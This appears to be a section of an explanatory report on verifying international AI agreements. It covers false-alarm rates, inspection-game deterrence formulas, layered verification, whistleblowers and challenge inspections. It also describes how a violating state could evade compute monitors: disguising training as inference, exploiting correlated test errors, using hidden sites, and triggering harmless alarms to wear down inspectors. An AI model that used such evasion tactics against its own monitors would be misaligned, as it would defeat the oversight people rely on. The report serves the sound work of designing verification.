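Even with a complete set of monitors, inspectors would have to decide whether to act on each alarm. How much they should trust an alarm depends on both how accurate the monitor is and how rare violations are.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose inspectors watch 1,000 clusters, one of which is secretly training a forbidden model. Suppose also that their test performs as well as Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which detected 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work as training. Those rates came from half-minute readings, so a test of whole clusters might do better or worse. At those rates, the test will almost certainly flag the violator, but it will also flag about 31 of the 999 honest clusters.

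chance that an alarm is genuine = 0.989 ÷ (0.989 + 30.6) ≈ 3 per cent

The alarm is still useful, because it raises the probability of a violation from 0.1 to 3 per cent. A cluster that passes the test has only about a 1 in 88,000 chance of being the violator, so inspectors can concentrate on about 32 sites. If they repeat the test every month, though, they will get nearly 370 false alarms a year.

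The example's low rate of violations is realistic. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on inspection theory, observes that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases.

A second test of the same quality helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Both tests would flag the violator 98 per cent of the time, but on average they would both flag only about one honest cluster, so about half of the double alarms would be genuine. A third independent test would raise that share to 97 per cent.

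The gain shrinks quickly if both tests give false alarms for the same reasons. Suppose half of the false alarms come from honest work that resembles training in both its power use and its network traffic. The second test then clears almost none of those clusters. About 16 honest clusters still trigger both alarms, and the chance that a double alarm is genuine is 6 per cent. If all the false alarms have a shared cause, the second test adds no information and the chance stays at 3 per cent.

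A violator can exploit the same weakness. If one disguise makes training pass as inference on both tests, neither raises an alarm, and inspectors who count the two clean results as independent evidence will be far too confident. Adding a less accurate test that fails for different reasons may help more than adding a second highly accurate test of the same kind.

### How much detection deters a violator

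Inspectors also want to deter violations, so they must consider what a violator stands to gain. Game theorists began studying this problem for arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the resulting field, which now also covers auditing and environmental surveillance. It treats inspection as an extension of statistical testing in which the inspected party chooses whether to break the rules.

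Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a simple version. A state that complies gets 0. A state that violates the agreement gains d if inspectors miss the violation and loses b if they detect it. With a detection probability of q, the violator can expect

(1 − q) × d − q × b

Complying is at least as good as violating when this is zero or less, which means

q ≥ d ÷ (d + b)

If a secret training run is worth 100 units to a state and the state would lose 300 if caught, inspectors need a detection probability of 100/400, or 25 per cent, to deter it. That is far below the classifier's 98.9 per cent. Even the plutonium balance that had a 6 per cent chance of detecting a missing 8 kg could deter a diversion if the loss from getting caught were about 16 times the value of the plutonium.

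Inspectors need a much higher chance of detection if the gain is decisive. A state that expects the run to give it a lasting military lead might value it at 2,700 units, which would raise the required chance to 90 per cent. Most of the gain may also come at the end. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) analyses violations whose value varies over time, such as a series of thefts where the last one completes the material for a bomb. A partly trained model may similarly be worth much less than a finished one, so inspectors should not relax late in a run.

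Doubtful punishment has a similar effect. Suppose the other parties punish a detected violation only with probability s, and otherwise the violator keeps its gain. The condition becomes

q ≥ d ÷ (s × (d + b))

In the first example, a 50 per cent chance of punishment doubles the required detection probability to 50 per cent. If the chance of punishment is below 25 per cent, the required detection probability exceeds 100 per cent, so no monitor could deter the violation.

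Enforcement is a serious problem for an agreement between great powers. The IAEA does not punish violators itself but reports them to other states, mainly through the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. The other party would probably have to impose the penalty itself, perhaps by resuming its own training.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives one reason that threat might work. If an uncoordinated race carries a significant risk of catastrophe for both sides, a state that restarts the race also harms itself, which reduces its gain from cheating. But the paper warns that an agreement based only on verification would be unstable if key states thought a sudden breach could be decisive. Almost immediate detection might leave the violator only hours to complete such a move.

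False alarms weaken deterrence too, because they make honesty less attractive. In Avenhaus's model, if an honest state has a probability α of suffering a false alarm, which costs it f, the condition is

q ≥ (d + f × α) ÷ (d + b)

With the original gains and losses, a false alarm rate of 3.06 per cent and a cost of 50 units per alarm raise the required probability only from 25 to 25.4 per cent. If inspectors flag 30 per cent of honest sites and each alarm costs 200 units, the required probability rises to 40 per cent.

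Inspectors who are free to stop checking are tempted to do so when everyone complies, because inspections then produce only false alarms. Once they stop, cheating becomes attractive again. Avenhaus shows that inspectors can avoid this by credibly announcing that they will always check, and by choosing a false alarm rate just high enough to make compliance the better choice. An inspectorate therefore has good reason to publish its rules for responding to alarms and to secure a budget that it cannot quietly cut.

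### Detecting a violation in time

A violator may finish before inspectors discover anything. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) models a violator whose gain grows with every period it goes undetected. In one example, restated here in quarters of a year, a thorough inspection at the end of the year finds any violation, and inspectors can make one extra visit at the end of the first, second or third quarter. The violator has to decide in advance when to start the violation.

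The best plan is to choose those dates with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. A violation that begins at the start of any of the first three quarters then lasts 11/6 quarters on average, or five and a half months. Without the extra visit, a violation that began in January would last all year. Inspectors can use this plan without knowing how much the violator would gain or lose, which they can usually estimate only roughly.

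Whether five and a half months is fast enough depends on the rule's compute threshold. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed needs about nine and a half months to perform 10^26 FLOP, but only three days to perform 10^24.

A policy can also deter a rational violator and still leave a large risk if somebody violates anyway. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the other side initially has 12 months in which to discover a secret advance. An average of about 0.032 discoveries a month, or one every 31 months, is enough for deterrence. But at that rate, a secret advance would succeed about 68 per cent of the time. Keeping its chance of success below 10 per cent would take a discovery rate about six times as high. A government that doubts its estimate of the rival's motives should probably aim for the higher rate.

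### Layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. Ideally, each layer can both check declared work and find undeclared work, so that one layer can fail without leaving a gap.

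Three layers that each have an independent 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation have a combined chance of 87.5 per cent, but a violator can choose where to cheat. If inspectors would detect 99 per cent of violations at declared sites but only 20 per cent in hidden buildings, a sensible violator uses a hidden building, and the system's detection probability is 20 per cent. That is too low to deter the violator in the first example, and better monitors at declared sites would not raise it.

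According to the paper, determined states will probably be able to get around the technical layers until researchers have done much more work on them. Programmes that rely on people could start sooner.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Human sources are valuable because they do not depend on the signatures imitated by cover activity. The engineers who set up disguised training know what it is, even if its power use looks routine.

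Developing a large model also takes many people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 listed contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many people, such as those who build and maintain data centres. If each of 529 people had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of revealing a violation, the chance of at least one doing so would be 93 per cent. With 30 carefully vetted people, it would be only 14 per cent, and automation may make such small teams more practical.

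An informant can make an ambiguous alarm much more persuasive. Suppose somebody reports 30 per cent of real violations, while staff at 1 per cent of honest sites make a false accusation. An accusation then multiplies the odds of a violation by 30, which raises the probability after the classifier's alarm from 3 to about 49 per cent. A second technical test did about as well, but only if its errors were independent of the classifier's, an assumption that is easier to defend for a human witness. Silence is weak evidence of compliance, since it reduces the odds of a violation by less than a third.

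Rewards encourage people to come forward, but they also attract false claims. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes an American programme that pays people who report securities fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Three informants against the bank Merrill Lynch shared 83 million dollars. If rewards raised the share of honest sites facing a false accusation from 1 to 5 per cent, the chance that an accusation is true in the example would fall from 49 to 16 per cent. Inspectors can limit false claims by paying only when independent evidence confirms the claim.

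In a closed state, an employee may have no safe way to contact inspectors. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, because a government could block calls and messages. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a possible arrangement in which the state would have to send relevant employees to a building that the inspectors had secured. Every visit would last the same length of time, so an informant would not stand out. Employees could also compare their employer's declarations with what they knew of their work, which might expose a false declaration even if they knew of no violation.

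The state could send impostors or coach its staff to lie. Inspectors could check identities against published research, and any impostor might report the deception. People telling the same lie may also contradict each other on details. Better lie detectors would help, but governments could abuse them, so the paper does not recommend developing them.

Human sources in closed states have a mixed record. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, and Soviet defectors revealed the size of Biopreparat, though only after it had kept its cover for about fifteen years. Hussein Kamel left Iraq only after the country had made its first admission, and Curveball invented his story. Human sources seem fairly good at exposing a large programme eventually, but much less dependable when inspectors have only a few months. Compulsory interviews might improve that record,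 though nobody has tried them on a secret AI project.

### From clarification to response

As with mobilising an army, inspectors can justify a less costly step at a lower probability of a violation. The table uses invented costs and assumes that stopping a violation would save 1,000 units.

| Step | Cost | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the operator for an explanation | 1 | 0.1% |
| Check the site's records and readings more closely | 20 | 2% |
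| Demand a challenge inspection | 100 | 10% |
| Make the site pause its chips | 300 | 30% |

A single alarm, which has a 3 per cent chance of being genuine, justifies the first two steps. An additional accusation justifies an inspection even if false accusations are common, and justifies a pause if they are rare. The table overstates the value of the milder steps, because a question is unlikely to stop a violation. But mild steps also produce evidence, so it usually makes sense to try them first unless the violation could be completed within days.

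Inspectors should be able to test an operator's explanation for an alarm. For example, an operator might say that an unusual power reading came from a weather simulation and let inspectors rerun part of the simulation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an earlier study of arms control that recommends a standing commission of experts to settle such questions before they become political disputes.

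In a challenge inspection, one party to a treaty demands that inspectors visit a particular site in another party's territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, gives its members this right, and the accused state may not refuse. The treaty's executive council can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. No member used the right in the treaty's first 25 years, although members publicly accused one another of violations during that time. The accusers may have feared finding nothing, revealing their sources or provoking a demand in return. Given the accusations, this is a more likely explanation than that the threat of inspection deterred violations.

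The IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea in February 1993, after its analysis of plutonium contradicted the country's declaration. The United States showed the agency's board satellite photographs of the suspected sites. North Korea refused to admit the inspectors and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal strengthened the case against North Korea, but other governments still had to decide what to do.

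An AI site could stop a training run and delete the model while inspectors were travelling. Deleting evidence helps the operator of a declared site less if it has already handed over hashes of the site's traffic. At an undeclared site, the best evidence would be the chips. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fills about 1,250 servers of eight chips each, and removing them unnoticed in a day or two would be hard.

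The accuser also has to convince other governments. In 2022 some doubted American warnings partly because they could not see the sources. Revealing a source may destroy it, but a government can use secret information to direct inspectors to a site, where they can gather evidence that everyone can examine. This works only if the site still contains evidence and the inspectors can get in.

If the evidence remains ambiguous, the other parties can impose a partial penalty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests this as a way to deter a state from combining several doubtful acts into one serious violation. Stronger responses include sanctions, cutting off chip supplies, and leaving the agreement. These would also harm a wrongly accused state, so they require much better evidence than a request to look inside a building does.

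### Inspections and legitimate secrets

If inspectors entered every site flagged in the first example, they would visit about 31 honest data centres for each violator. Any of these honest centres might contain valuable models, customers' messages or military work. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues say the central political challenge for some AI agreements is the conflict between showing compliance and protecting security. They think five years of serious effort could make rules on computing in data centres verifiable, using equipment that keeps the data private. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where states have the most to hide.

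How much an inspection reveals depends on what information leaves the building. One pass-or-fail answer a day for ten years adds up to less than 500 bytes, while a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 billion bytes, so it is impossible to leak the model through those answers. A detailed report is riskier, because a few kilobytes might be enough to describe a new training method.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends increasing access gradually. The automated tests could first report more detail, then some of the operator's own employees could check the declarations, and inspectors would read the code themselves only as a last resort. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly allows "managed access", which lets a state cover sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. Such protections give a violator places to hide things, but few states would accept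 inspections without them. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, faster detection can help deter violations but still be too great a burden for states to join voluntarily.

### Producing harmless alarms on purpose

An operator could try to accustom the inspectors to false alarms, as an army does to its neighbours with repeated exercises. It might run unusual but permitted jobs that trigger the monitor, explain each one, and start the forbidden training once the inspectors stop coming.

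Inspectors can resist this without visiting every flagged site. If the required detection probability is 25 per cent and the monitor detects 98.9 per cent of violations, they need to investigate only about 25.3 per cent of alarms, or about eight of the 32 sites in the first example. This assumes that each investigation establishes whether there was a violation. Inspectors must choose the alarms at random, and a site's record of harmless alarms must not reduce its chance of selection. If the gain from cheating is decisive and the required detection probability is 90 per cent, they have to investigate about 91 per cent of alarms.

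Frequent alarms are also suspicious, because an honest site tested monthly has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of three or more false alarms in a year if errors are independent. But an innocent site that does unusual work could easily have that many, since the same job may trigger the monitor every month. Inspectors should study the job and, if it proves harmless, add it to their reference recordings.

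Investigations also take up the operator's time, which discourages it from causing alarms deliberately. A rich government might accept the lost time. It could also falsely accuse its rival, to exhaust the inspectors or to get them into a site it wanted to learn about. Charging the accuser for unfounded demands would reduce this abuse, but a high charge would discourage honest governments from acting on suggestive but incomplete evidence.
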